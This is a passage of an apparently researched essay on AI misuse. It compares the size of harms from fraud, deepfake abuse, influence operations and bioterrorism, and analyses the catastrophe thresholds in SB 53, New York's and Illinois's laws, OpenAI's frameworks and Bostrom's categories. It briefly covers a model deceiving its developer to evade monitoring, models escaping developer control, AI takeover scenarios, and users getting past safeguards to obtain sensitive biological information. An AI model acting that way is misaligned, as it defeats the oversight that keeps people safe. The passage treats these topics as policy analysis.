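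The two results are compatible because answering a question about a procedure takes knowledge, while carrying it out also takes steady hands, practice and the ability to tell what has gone wrong. A September 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, also concludes that uplift may be much larger for digital analysis than for physical work. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 experts and forecasters to predict the results of the laboratory trial. The median guess was that 27 per cent of the people with AI would succeed, about five times the true figure, and virologists overestimated the most. After learning the result, the participants cut their median estimate of the yearly risk of a large human-caused outbreak only slightly, from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

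A trial of mid-2025 models is also weak evidence about the much stronger ones available now. The company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes a test of a newer model in which 20 people planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus but did no laboratory work. The test compared the newer model with Kimi K3, which anyone could already use, so it measured marginal risk and not the uplift from AI as a whole. The result was not statistically significant, but with so few participants, only a very large difference was likely to be.

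Estimates of deaths require several further assumptions. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* puts the toll of an engineered epidemic at 2.5 million, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. The paper's headline figures imply a lower average because they summarize simulations and do not multiply out exactly. Its scenario assumes a 10-percentage-point rise in graduates' ability to make a virus, which nobody has observed. The laboratory trial found no gain, though a gain of about 10 percentage points was just within its margin of error. The trial's tasks were also easier than making influenza. The estimate of expected deaths in this scenario ranges from about 1,200 to 305,000 a year, a roughly 250-fold difference.

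Terrorists have so far done much less damage with germs. The anthrax letters of 2001, which the FBI attributed to a trained specialist, killed five people. Researchers have studied AI's contribution to chemical weapons less than its contribution to biological ones. The harm from a chemical attack is also easier to bound, because a poison does not spread from one victim to the next.

### How many orders of magnitude?

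The table puts these harms side by side. It omits cyberattacks, which range from a stolen password to an attack on a power grid.

| Harm | Typical harm per incident | Number of incidents | Worst recorded case | Worst case that authors consider possible | AI's own share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | About $40,000 per complaint | 22,364 complaints to the FBI in 2025 | About $25 million (Arup) | General loss of trust in recordings, including evidence in court | Counted from victims' reports; uplift unmeasured |
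| Blackmail and fake intimate images | Distress and humiliation, often with no financial loss | 2.2% of people surveyed in ten countries report being victims | Suicide | Targets driven out of public life | Assumed to be large |
| Influence operations | Little visible effect | No reliable count | No large effect established | Failure of democratic institutions | Measured in experiments, not in real campaigns |
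| Biological and chemical attacks | None known with AI | None known with AI | None known with AI | 2.5 million deaths in an epidemic, and perhaps 10 million | Skills measured in trials; effect on deaths assumed |

Comparing the rows requires a common unit. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* equates 12,000 deaths with about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million per death. At that rate, an epidemic that killed 2.5 million people would cost about $21 trillion, 500 million times the average loss from an AI-related fraud. AI misuse therefore covers harms that differ in size by almost nine orders of magnitude.

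Even so, 10 million deaths is less than 1 per cent of the 1.25 billion that would meet Bostrom's threshold. An AI-assisted epidemic could be the worst crime in history and still fall far short of devastating civilization. Only more extreme possibilities, such as the civilization-ending pathogen that Sotos considers, would meet the threshold in one attack. Such an attack would extend the range of harms beyond eleven orders of magnitude.

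### The case for one broad category

One reason to group these harms together is that people can use the same models to cause all of them. A company trains a general-purpose model, not separate systems for fraud and biology, and then has to decide what the model should refuse, whom to bar from using it, and whether to publish its weights (the numbers that make it work, which let anyone who has them run it). Publishing the weights makes every kind of misuse harder to prevent, because users can remove the safeguards and the company can't recall the model.

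Many safeguards also work in much the same way against a scammer as against a terrorist, including filters on requests and answers, checks on customers' identity and bans on abusive accounts. The ways around them are similar too. Almost 90 per cent of the participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues reported little difficulty in getting sensitive biological information despite the models' safeguards. A trick for evading a filter may spread among petty criminals long before anyone more dangerous tries it, so a company that ignored small offences would lose an early warning.

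When someone makes a request, their intent may be visible, but the size of the harm is often unknown. An email impersonating a hospital's IT department could start a $500 theft or an attack that closes the hospital. Grey and Segerie defend sorting risks by cause on similar grounds, because it helps show where intervention would be most effective.

### The case against it

Shared intent is a weaker reason to group all AI misuse together than it seems. Criminal law considers intent too, but it still grades offences by their results, and a single rate for violence that counted a shove and a massacre as one incident each would be of little use. Almost all recorded incidents of AI misuse are fraud, abuse and other crimes of limited size. Biological misuse could still account for most of the expected cost, since the $893 million in reported losses is less than 1 per cent of the $100 billion a year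 in the bioterrorism scenario. The sum of recorded losses and a conjectured cost would be hard to interpret.

The harms also differ in how much failure people can tolerate. Suppose a filter stops 95 per cent of 1,000 attempts at misuse. If the attempts are frauds worth $40,000 each, the filter prevents $38 million of losses and lets through $2 million, which is a good result. If they are attempts to make a pathogen that could kill millions, 50 would-be attackers still get help, and only one of them has to succeed to cause a disaster.

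Developers already treat biological misuse and fraud differently. In 2025 several companies added special safeguards against biological misuse because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make weapons. The potential death toll is a good reason to act without proof. If companies applied the same rule to fraud, their models would have to refuse nearly any request for a persuasive letter, since no company can rule out that a swindler will use one.

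Much of the protection against AI misuse lies outside the model, and it differs greatly from one kind of harm to another. Banks can delay suspicious transfers and call the customer back. Schools and websites can remove abusive images and support the victims. An epidemic calls for vaccines, disease surveillance and controls on laboratory materials.

The arguments for counting a wide range of harms as misuse are strongest for a company that has to spot bad conduct on its own service, and much weaker for anyone estimating how much harm to expect. Grading misuse by severity, as Grey and Segerie do, resolves most of the objections. Grading works well for biology, where a fairly narrow set of questions signals the possibility of mass death, but less well for skills such as writing and programming, where the same request may lead to a harmless result, a small theft or a very large loss.

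## Where do laws and AI companies draw the line for catastrophe?

Lawmakers in three American states have set the same minimum size for an AI catastrophe: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. OpenAI uses almost the same thresholds to meet its legal duties and much higher ones for its own purposes. All of these thresholds are far above the harm from a typical AI-assisted fraud and far below Bostrom's threshold.

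### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and places its heaviest duties on those with revenues above $500 million a year. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), the act's purpose is to produce evidence. Policymakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. The act therefore requires companies to disclose how they assess and manage the dangers, and gives government bodies some means of checking.

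Most of these duties depend on the term "catastrophic risk". In the text of the law, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, this means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or to property damage or loss above $1 billion, "arising from a single incident". The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

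- giving "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The condition about oversight leaves out much misuse. If a terrorist makes a nerve agent with a model's expert help and kills 60 people, the attack counts, however closely he directs the model. But if he uses the model to plan a bombing with ordinary explosives and kills 300, the attack doesn't count. A cyberattack that costs $5 billion is also outside the definition if human hackers supervised it throughout. A hacker might choose the target and leave an AI agent to do everything else, so the definition's scope will depend heavily on how much supervision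 counts as "meaningful".

A developer also need not count the risk from information that people can already get, in much the same form, from a source other than a foundation model (a broad, general-purpose AI model). The law thus includes a test of uplift, compared with a world without such models. The exclusion covers a poison recipe on a public website, but not one available only from rival chatbots. Lost share value does not count as damage either. If a cyberattack cost a company $300 million in stolen funds and repairs and cut its stock-market value by $3 billion, only the $300 million would count.

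The bar for reporting an incident is sometimes much lower. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, and must alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. Unauthorized access to a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, counts as such an incident if it injures even one person. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts even if nobody is hurt, as long as it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes also counts, although it is unclear whether that harm must pass the 50-person or $1 billion limit. Ordinary fraud by people using a chatbot does not count, however large it is.

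In the act's opening findings, the legislature mentions hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, but does not explain why it chose thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion.

### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York originally set a different threshold from California's. As the law firm Cooley explains in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, set it at 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damages. The act also prohibited large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of such harm. In March 2026 Hochul signed amendments that removed the prohibition, lowered the number of casualties to more than 50, and required the harm to come from a single incident. The definition in the amending bill,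 New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, matches California's almost word for word. New York requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days.

The amended act and a similar Illinois law both take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to the other two. The law firm's summary includes "fraud" among the crimes covered, while an earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has "theft by false pretense". Stealing by deception can therefore be a qualifying cause in all three states if a model does it unsupervised. The Illinois bill also required yearly outside audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

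Congress has not yet passed such a law. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that in July 2026 members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set national standards for assessing catastrophic risk. The AI company Anthropic has also shown lawmakers its own draft bill, which would let the government block a model only if there were a "foreseeable, imminent risk" that the model would cause over $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). These thresholds match California's, but the draft covers fewer causes. Politico's account, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), lists only biological weapons, models that evade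 their developers' control, and cyberattacks, not theft or fraud.

### OpenAI's two thresholds and the European Union

OpenAI has one framework to satisfy the law and another to set its own standard. The legal one, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, is the company's published framework under SB 53 and its public summary for the European Union's code of practice on general-purpose AI. Its "systemic" risks include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. Injuries are not listed, but the word "include" leaves room for other severe harms.

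OpenAI covers a broader set of causes than California does: cyber offense, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Cyber offense includes helping malicious people attack on a larger scale, with no condition about human oversight. Harmful manipulation includes influence operations and election interference, whose harm is hard to measure against thresholds of 50 deaths or $1 billion. OpenAI calls its approach to that category exploratory and doesn't yet estimate the probability or severity of the harm.

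Company staff can't wait for 50 deaths before adding safeguards, so OpenAI translates the harm it fears into tiers of capability that it can test for in advance. In biology and chemistry, for example, a model reaches the second of three tiers if it can meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background create a known threat. OpenAI measures this help against the tools available in 2021, so help that every chatbot now gives still counts. If the risk is still unacceptable after safeguards, OpenAI promises not to release the model until it has done more to reduce that risk.

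OpenAI's own standard is far higher. Its *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says this high bar ensures that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its safeguards also address many smaller harms.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives no figure for deaths or damage. It defines a systemic risk as one with a significant impact on the EU market, because of a model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, which can spread at scale. This wording can cover a damaged election or a wave of small crimes, but reasonable officials could disagree about whether a given case qualifies. SB 53's figures make the size of the harm easier to judge,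 but they leave out harms that can't be counted in casualties or dollars.

### One large incident or a running total

A per-incident threshold applies to the harm from one event, while a cumulative threshold applies to the total harm from many events over a stated period. SB 53 sets a per-incident threshold of $1 billion, and theft by deception is one of the causes it covers. Suppose AI agents, working without supervision, commit 10,000 frauds in a year and steal $200,000 each time. The victims lose $2 billion in total, but the frauds don't count because each one is far below the threshold. A single unsupervised theft of $1.1 billion would count, although it does about half as much damage.

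The table applies the same case to each threshold that has a figure, roughly in order of size. For the larger of OpenAI's thresholds, it uses the lowest natural reading, 2,000 people or $200 billion. The last row uses the world population and output figures given earlier.

| Threshold | People | Money | What must pass the limit | Do the 10,000 frauds count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, and the New York and Illinois laws | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | One incident | No, each is too small |
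| Anthropic's draft bill | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Probably one incident, as in California | No, fraud is not a listed cause |
| OpenAI, legal framework | More than 50 killed | $1 billion | One incident | No, each is too small |
| RAISE Act as first signed | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | Single incident not specified | Possibly |
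| OpenAI, own standard | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Single incident not specified | No, the total is 1 per cent of the limit |
| Bostrom's civilizational devastation | About 1.25 billion killed | More than $63 trillion a year for over a decade | The whole wave of destruction | No |

SB 53 doesn't define "incident", so it is unclear whether the frauds are 10,000 incidents or one. If 10,000 unrelated swindlers each defraud one victim, there are plainly 10,000 incidents. If a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to the next) empties 10,000 bank accounts overnight, that is surely a single incident. If one criminal sets one AI agent to commit frauds for a year, a court might count them either way. Under Bostrom's definition, hundreds of separate bombings can be one event because one discovery made them all possible. If judges applied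 that reasoning here, every fraud committed with the same model would belong to one incident, and the word "single" would exclude almost nothing.

There are good practical reasons for counting one incident at a time. A 15-day deadline can run from the incident's discovery, and investigators can ask what a particular model contributed to it. A running total provides no clear date to start a deadline, and it may pass the threshold through ordinary growth in crime. AI-related losses reported to the FBI in 2025 came to $893 million. A 12 per cent rise would bring them to $1 billion, and they would probably pass that threshold every year afterwards. Growth in cybercrime alone might eventually push losses past even the larger thresholds that companies use.

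A cumulative threshold also requires several decisions that a per-incident one avoids. Lawmakers would have to choose a period, because 10,000 frauds that cause $2 billion in losses exceed a limit of $1 billion a year if they all happen in one year, but not if they are spread over five years at $400 million a year. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether to add up losses for each model, each developer or the whole industry, and whether to count only the additional losses caused by AI, which could bring the $2 billion below the limit.

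Ten separate cyberattacks that each did $900 million of damage would cost $9 billion in total, and still none of them would meet SB 53's definition. A law could set one limit for a single incident, such as $1 billion, and a much larger one for a year's losses above an agreed baseline. The baseline would be hard to estimate, but an imprecise figure is less of a problem in a law meant to gather evidence about AI risks than in one meant to punish somebody.

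### How much money equals a death?

Any threshold that combines deaths and dollars implies an exchange rate between them. SB 53's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion imply a rate of $20 million per person, whether the person is killed or seriously injured.

A California Assembly committee analysis describes an earlier version of SB 53 with a threshold of more than 100 people and the same $1 billion, which implies $10 million per person. The first RAISE Act had the same rate. Lawmakers in both states then cut the number of people to 50 and kept the $1 billion, which doubled the damage treated as equal to one casualty. OpenAI's higher standard implies about $100 million per person if "thousands" means 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion, though the words are vague enough to allow a rate several times higher or lower.

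An event qualifies under SB 53 if it passes either of two limits, 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Events that do more than $20 million of damage per casualty reach the damage limit first, and those that do less reach the casualty limit first. A cyberattack that does $2 billion of damage and kills three hospital patients qualifies on damage alone, while a gas release that kills 60 people and does $30 million of damage qualifies on deaths alone. In practice, the casualty limit decides most cases involving weapons, and the damage limit decides most cases of computer crime.

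SB 53 also doesn't add the two kinds of harm together. An attack that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would exceed neither limit, even though the harm would total $1.7 billion at the rate the limits imply, while an attack that seriously injured 51 people and damaged nothing would qualify.

The bioterrorism paper discussed earlier used a rate of roughly $8 million per death. At that rate, $1 billion is equivalent to about 120 deaths, so SB 53's money limit is more than twice as high as its casualty limit of 50 people. Inflation will slowly reduce the difference. If prices rise by 3 per cent a year, $1 billion will be worth about $740 million in today's money after ten years. California's Department of Technology must review the act's definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer every year, but not its definition of catastrophic risk.

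Bostrom's thresholds imply a much lower rate of about $500,000 per death, one-fortieth of SB 53's. He treats losing half of world output for ten years, about $630 trillion, as being as bad as 1.25 billion deaths. This rate is a by-product of his two thresholds rather than a price he put on life, and the same is probably true of SB 53's. Even so, at SB 53's $20 million per death, 1.25 billion deaths would equal about 200 years of world output, so a money limit set at that rate would have no practical use at Bostrom's scale.

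### What each threshold is for

Bostrom's threshold of 1.25 billion deaths is 25 million times SB 53's threshold of 50. Killing that many people over ten years would take about 6,800 incidents of SB 53's minimum size every day.

Much of that gap comes from the different consequences of crossing each threshold. Under SB 53, a large developer has to publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. It can be fined up to $1 million per violation for things like failing to publish, failing to report or breaking its own framework, but releasing a dangerous model is not in itself a violation. With duties this light, a fairly low threshold does little harm even if it is sometimes wrong. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report on the three state laws, John Bailey argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes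 faster than detailed rules can follow. OpenAI's threshold of thousands of deaths has heavier consequences because it determines where the company applies its strongest safeguards, which can delay a product or make it less useful. Bostrom's threshold has to justify a change in the world order.

By this reasoning, SB 53's threshold for misuse is arguably too high. If the worst consequence for a developer is writing a report, it would be reasonable to require reports of frauds and cyberattacks that cause far less than $1 billion in damage. The act already requires a report when a loss of control injures one person. But thousands of reports about ordinary fraud could make the few important ones hard to find.

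New York's amendments also fit the pattern, intentionally or not, because lawmakers removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and lowered the casualty threshold at the same time. Anthropic's draft departs from it, because it would let the government block a model at the same threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. The draft makes this power harder to use by requiring an "imminent" danger, which raises the required probability instead of the required harm. SB 53 requires only a foreseeable and material risk, which might be a small chance of disaster some years away.

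## Can many small harms add up to civilizational devastation?

Limited harms could devastate civilization only if they piled up much faster than people repaired them. Bostrom sets the threshold for civilizational devastation at the death of about 1.25 billion people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. Limited harms might reach it in three ways. A few people who want destruction might each ruin a city. A great many ordinary people might each do slight damage because they benefit from it. Or repeated harm might weaken institutions until they collapse under a shock they would once have survived.

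AI fraud and impersonation are a good test case because the incidents are small and common, and many people fear lasting damage to trust. If criminals can fake anybody's voice or face, people may stop believing phone calls, video evidence and official warnings.

### A few destroyers

Easy nukes are a Type-1 vulnerability because many separate attacks add up to civilizational devastation. Hundreds of people acting independently would each destroy a city before anyone could build a defense, and the losses would accumulate because deaths are irreversible.

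Fraud does far too little damage per incident to add up to civilizational devastation. The average loss in AI-related complaints to the FBI is $40,000. At that size, criminals would need 1.6 billion successful frauds a year, or one for every five people alive, to take half of world output. Most victims could not pay that much, since world output per person is about $15,000 a year.

Theft mostly transfers wealth rather than destroying it. A thief who steals $40,000 usually spends it, and somebody else earns it. Output falls only because thieves and the people fighting them waste effort, and because frightened people do less business. If fraud could ever devastate civilization, it would have to do so through that lost business, so the rest of the test concerns trust rather than stolen money.

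### Ordinary people and slight damage

A Type-2b vulnerability can exist even if nobody wants to devastate civilization. Bostrom illustrates it with a worse version of global warming. When he wrote, typical forecasts were for 3 to 4.5°C of warming by 2100 without significant action. He imagines a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, so that the same emissions would cause 15 or 20°C of warming. Fossil fuels might also have been cheaper and clean energy harder to develop. No single driver or farmer could devastate civilization in that world, and hardly any would want to, but their combined emissions would.

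The danger depends on an incentive that appeals to most people. Global warming would not be a problem if only a small fraction of those able to drive did so. Bostrom imagines an action that saves anyone who takes it a fraction X of their yearly income, but devastates civilization if half the world takes it. He thinks an X of less than 1 per cent might be enough to tempt half of humanity, which is less than $150 for someone on $15,000 a year. He bases this on how little most people give to global charity, though he allows that people might sacrifice more to avoid causing harm than to do good. Doubling people's altruism, so that it took 2 per cent to tempt them instead of 1, would help only if the gain lay between those two figures.

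Good policing within each country would not be enough either, because governments would still have to agree on what to forbid. They sometimes do, as when they phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer under the Montreal Protocol. Grey and Segerie attribute the protocol's success to a clear scientific consensus, available substitutes, and financial help for developing countries. They expect AI to be harder to govern because it develops faster, involves more kinds of actors, and affects competition more immediately.

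They also retell the Production Web, a story with the structure of a Type-2b vulnerability. Companies automate one department at a time because it saves money. Automated buyers prefer suppliers whose software replies in seconds, so firms that wait for a human manager lose business. Governments that insist on human oversight lose factories to governments that do not. By the time people notice the pattern, so much of the economy depends on these systems that switching them off would cause a collapse. The story shows how ordinary incentives could lead to this outcome without anyone misusing AI, but not how likely it is.

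Fraud, unlike emissions, has victims with a good reason to fight back. Someone who loses their savings complains, and a bank that has to refund them has a reason to pay for better checks. A ton of carbon dioxide harms everyone slightly, so nobody has much reason to pay to prevent it.

Petty dishonesty comes closer to Type-2b. An employee might pad an expense claim with an AI-made receipt, or a driver might add a dent to a photograph for the insurer. If half the population did this, photographs and receipts would become worthless as evidence. Employers and insurers would probably switch to other evidence, such as payment records sent directly by shops. The switch would be expensive, but much of the cost would be one-off. Trade could recover even if people never trusted a photographed receipt again.

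### How damage levels off

A simple model shows why it matters so much whether harm heals. Let D be the amount of world output lost each year because people trust one another less. Each year new frauds add an amount a to this loss, and people repair a fraction r of what was already there. Next year's loss is therefore

(1 − r) × D + a.

The loss stops growing when repair equals new damage (r × D = a), so it levels off at D = a/r. A bath with the tap running and the plug out behaves similarly, because deeper water drains faster.

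Suppose that AI fraud adds $100 billion of new damage to trust every year and that people repair 20 per cent of the damage each year. Both figures are invented, but the first is generous, at more than 100 times the AI-related losses reported to the FBI in 2025 and more than five times the reported losses from all online fraud. Starting from zero, the yearly loss would be $336 billion after five years and $446 billion after ten, and it would level off at $500 billion, about 0.4 per cent of world output. Bostrom's economic bar, $63 trillion a year, is 126 times as high.

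The table changes the assumptions and keeps world output fixed at $126 trillion.

| Assumption | Yearly loss | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion of new damage a year, 20% repaired | Levels off at $500 billion | 0.4% |
| Ten times as much new damage | Levels off at $5 trillion | 4% |
| Repair ten times slower | Approaches $5 trillion over more than a century | 4% |
| Both changes together | Approaches $50 trillion over more than a century | 40% |
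| New damage starts at $100 billion and grows 40% a year, 20% repaired | Passes $63 trillion in the 18th year | More than 50% |

Only the last case meets the bar. It requires new damage from fraud to grow by 40 per cent a year for 17 years, until a single year's frauds add $30 trillion, nearly a quarter of world output. Victims, banks and governments would have to go all that time without getting better at preventing fraud. If the repair rate doubled whenever the new damage doubled, the loss would settle at the same level as before.

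Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that institutions learned to manage serious hazards in aviation, medicine and finance, but that institutions can improve and still fall behind. For fraud, the record of adaptation is a good reason to expect a limit on the harm, but not to expect that limit to be low.

The model also assumes that damage arrives steadily, but it could come as a sudden shock if incidents are connected. As Sienicki and Sienicki explain, expected losses add up whether or not incidents are connected, but connections change the chance of many severe losses at once. If 100 banks each have a 1 per cent chance every year of losing $1 billion to voice fraud, their total expected loss is $1 billion a year. If the banks use different checks and fail independently, they will practically never all fail together. If they all buy the same voice-recognition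 system, there may be a 1 per cent chance of losing $100 billion in one year, with the same average loss.

### Weakening until a shock

Steady damage would matter less if society's ability to repair it stayed the same. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes how that ability might fail. She contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. On the decisive hypothesis, the cause is an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

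*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) places her account beside an older Bostrom scenario, in which evolutionary development slowly erodes humanity's potential or its core values. Bostrom called that kind of ending a "whimper".

Kasirzadeh's illustration is set in 2040. Deepfakes have made public debate nearly impossible, household devices give criminals an easy way in, governments watch their citizens closely, and automation has eliminated almost 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, people who no longer believe official statements riot, and governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

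Fraud and impersonation have a more plausible part in this scenario than in the other two. The blackout starts the collapse, so they only have to slow the recovery, not destroy half the economy themselves. For example, people might ignore a real emergency broadcast because they had heard too many fake ones.

In the stock model, suppose a shock cuts world output by 60 per cent and people repair 20 per cent of the remaining loss each year. After one year the shortfall is 48 per cent, already below Bostrom's 50 per cent threshold. For it to remain above 50 per cent after ten years, the repair rate would have to be less than 1.8 per cent a year. Distrust would have to slow repair by more than nine-tenths, on top of a shock many times worse than the pandemic slump of 2020.

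A tipping point would make it easier for small harms to add up. Suppose people repair 20 per cent of the accumulated damage each year while the total is below $1 trillion, but only 2 per cent when it is above that, because distrust has by then weakened the courts, banks and newspapers that do the repairing. With $100 billion of new damage a year, the total normally stays at $500 billion. If a shock pushed it past $1 trillion, it would rise slowly toward $5 trillion instead of falling back. That would be a serious and lasting harm, but only 4 per cent of world output.

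To reach the bar from there, damage would have to cause more damage. *Resilience* (2026), a paper on breakdown and recovery, calls this positive feedback and gives the example of the Covid pandemic, when a shrinking number of nurses had to care for a growing number of patients. If losses from distrust grew by 20 per cent a year once they passed $1 trillion, in addition to the $100 billion of new fraud, the total would exceed $63 trillion after 21 years. Small harms could therefore reach the bar only if this feedback stayed stronger than repair for decades, or if a very large shock came from some other source.

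Fraud probably has feedback in the opposite direction too. A swindler who imitates a grandson's voice needs grandparents who believe what they hear on the phone. As trust falls, fewer people are fooled and the crime pays less. Trust could still settle at a harmfully low level, since no swindler has a reason to hold back to preserve the trust they all exploit.

### Profit-seeking crime

Fraud fits neither Type-1 nor Type-2b neatly. Type-1 concerns the apocalyptic residual, and swindlers do not belong to it. They want money, so they need working banks and a world where money is worth having. Type-2b requires an incentive that a large part of the population acts on. Many people could gain far more than 1 per cent of their income from fraud, but only a small minority commit it.

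The wording of Type-2b leaves some room for argument because it requires only that a great many actors "face incentives" to do slight damage, and almost everybody faces an incentive to steal. But Bostrom also explains that these incentives must lead many people to act. The incentive to commit fraud does not, because conscience, fear of punishment and lack of skill stop most people.

Profit can also motivate the destroyers in a Type-1 scenario. Bostrom includes extortionists among the people who would use easy nukes, noting that hackers have already disabled city services for ransom. He expects far fewer people to be willing to threaten a nuclear explosion than to hack a computer. In general, a smaller fraction of people are willing to commit an act the more harm it does, so a crime can become more dangerous either by attracting more people or by doing more damage each time.

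AI could push crime toward either Type-1 or Type-2b. If one in a thousand of the world's roughly 6 billion adults became an AI swindler and took $100,000 a year, they would steal $600 billion. Stealing $63 trillion at the same rate would take about 630 million swindlers, or one adult in ten. If AI made fraud so easy, safe and impersonal that this many people took part, the threat would look much more like Type-2b. If it let a few criminals each do billions of dollars of damage, the threat would look more like Type-1. Removing the need for skill makes both more likely. But it does little to weaken conscience, and the Type-2b case would take a hundred times as many swindlers as the first example.

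### Objections to the accumulative view

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to Covid, which began in one region and disrupted economies everywhere. But the example works at least as well against her, because the rebound of 2021 is strong evidence that an interconnected economy can also recover quickly.

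Kasirzadeh's conclusion is about existential catastrophe, a higher bar than civilizational devastation. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that neither severe harm nor a failure to recover within some finite period shows that the harm is permanent. Bostrom's economic bar for devastation requires the harm to last only a little more than ten years. A weaker version of Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, which she calls "accumulative AI catastrophic risk", is therefore easier to defend and closer to the question here.

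In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept much of her picture. They think inequality, lost trust and a declining free press matter more than a sudden AI catastrophe. But they attribute these harms to people and companies pursuing their own interests, and object that her account relies heavily on attackers. They consider such harms extremely serious but "unlikely to be existential". They recommend resilience, which includes protecting the press, setting up early-warning systems and making AI widely available for defense. In the stock model, most of these measures raise the repair rate, so they would help even if no tipping point exists.

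Other writers reach a different conclusion from similar premises. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes an argument that AI is more likely to gradually worsen present problems into a slow-moving disaster than to cause a takeover. On this argument, serious harm deserves more attention than existential harm because it is more likely. Kasirzadeh uses the same gradual worsening to argue that present and existential harms should be considered together. The two arguments differ on whether there is a limit to the damage that gradual worsening can do.

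The distinction also affects arguments for optimism. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne organize the debate around "survival stories", or ways humanity might escape destruction by AI. In one, AI systems become extremely powerful but people align them with human values. Vredenburgh's *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* draws on Kasirzadeh to argue that the survival-story model needs to cover more ways for a threat to arise. A story that rules out a sudden takeover may not rule out a slow decline.

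### Telling accumulation from chronic harm

In response to the complaint that her hypothesis is too complex to test, Kasirzadeh calls for better monitoring. She admits that nobody yet knows which signals would show that society is near a threshold, and her diagram of the accumulative path allows for temporary recoveries. A few good or bad years are therefore not enough to refute or confirm the hypothesis.

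Rising losses alone are weak evidence that harms are building towards devastation, because they are just as consistent with chronic harm. If AI fraud doubled in five years while the repair rate stayed the same, the loss would settle at twice its former level. The accumulative view predicts that the repair rate will fall as damage grows. At a repair rate of 20 per cent a year, half of the damage from a shock disappears in about three years, but at 2 per cent it takes 34. Researchers could follow how long people take to resume normal banking or online shopping after each large wave of fraud. Recovery times of five, six and five months would suggest chronic harm, while five, nine and sixteen months after waves of similar size would be a warning that the repair rate is falling.

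It would also help to know whether damage from one harm makes others worse. If towns hit hardest by voice fraud later responded more slowly to telephone flood warnings than similar towns, that would be evidence that separate harms were combining. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, argue that accumulation is more than a count of small failures, because repetition can make a false claim more credible and the order of events can change their effect. A later correction can also weaken a harmful pattern.

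A four-week experiment with chatbots shows how hard it is to establish cause. The researchers assigned people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation, and found no significant effect on the outcomes they measured. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but this might be because unhappy people used it more. Studies of trust face the same problem, since someone who already distrusts banks may be more likely to notice and report a fraud. Researchers would need to measure trust before any fraud occurred, then spend several years following victims and similar people who were not defrauded.

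## Do automated cyberattacks belong in either class?

In an automated cyberattack, an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out a series of steps on its own, does much of the work that a human hacker used to do. Most such attacks are AI misuse, because somebody uses the agent to steal, extort or destroy. Whether they could also amount to a Type-1 vulnerability is less clear, because attacks are multiplying quickly but each one still does little damage by Bostrom's standard.

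### The rise since September

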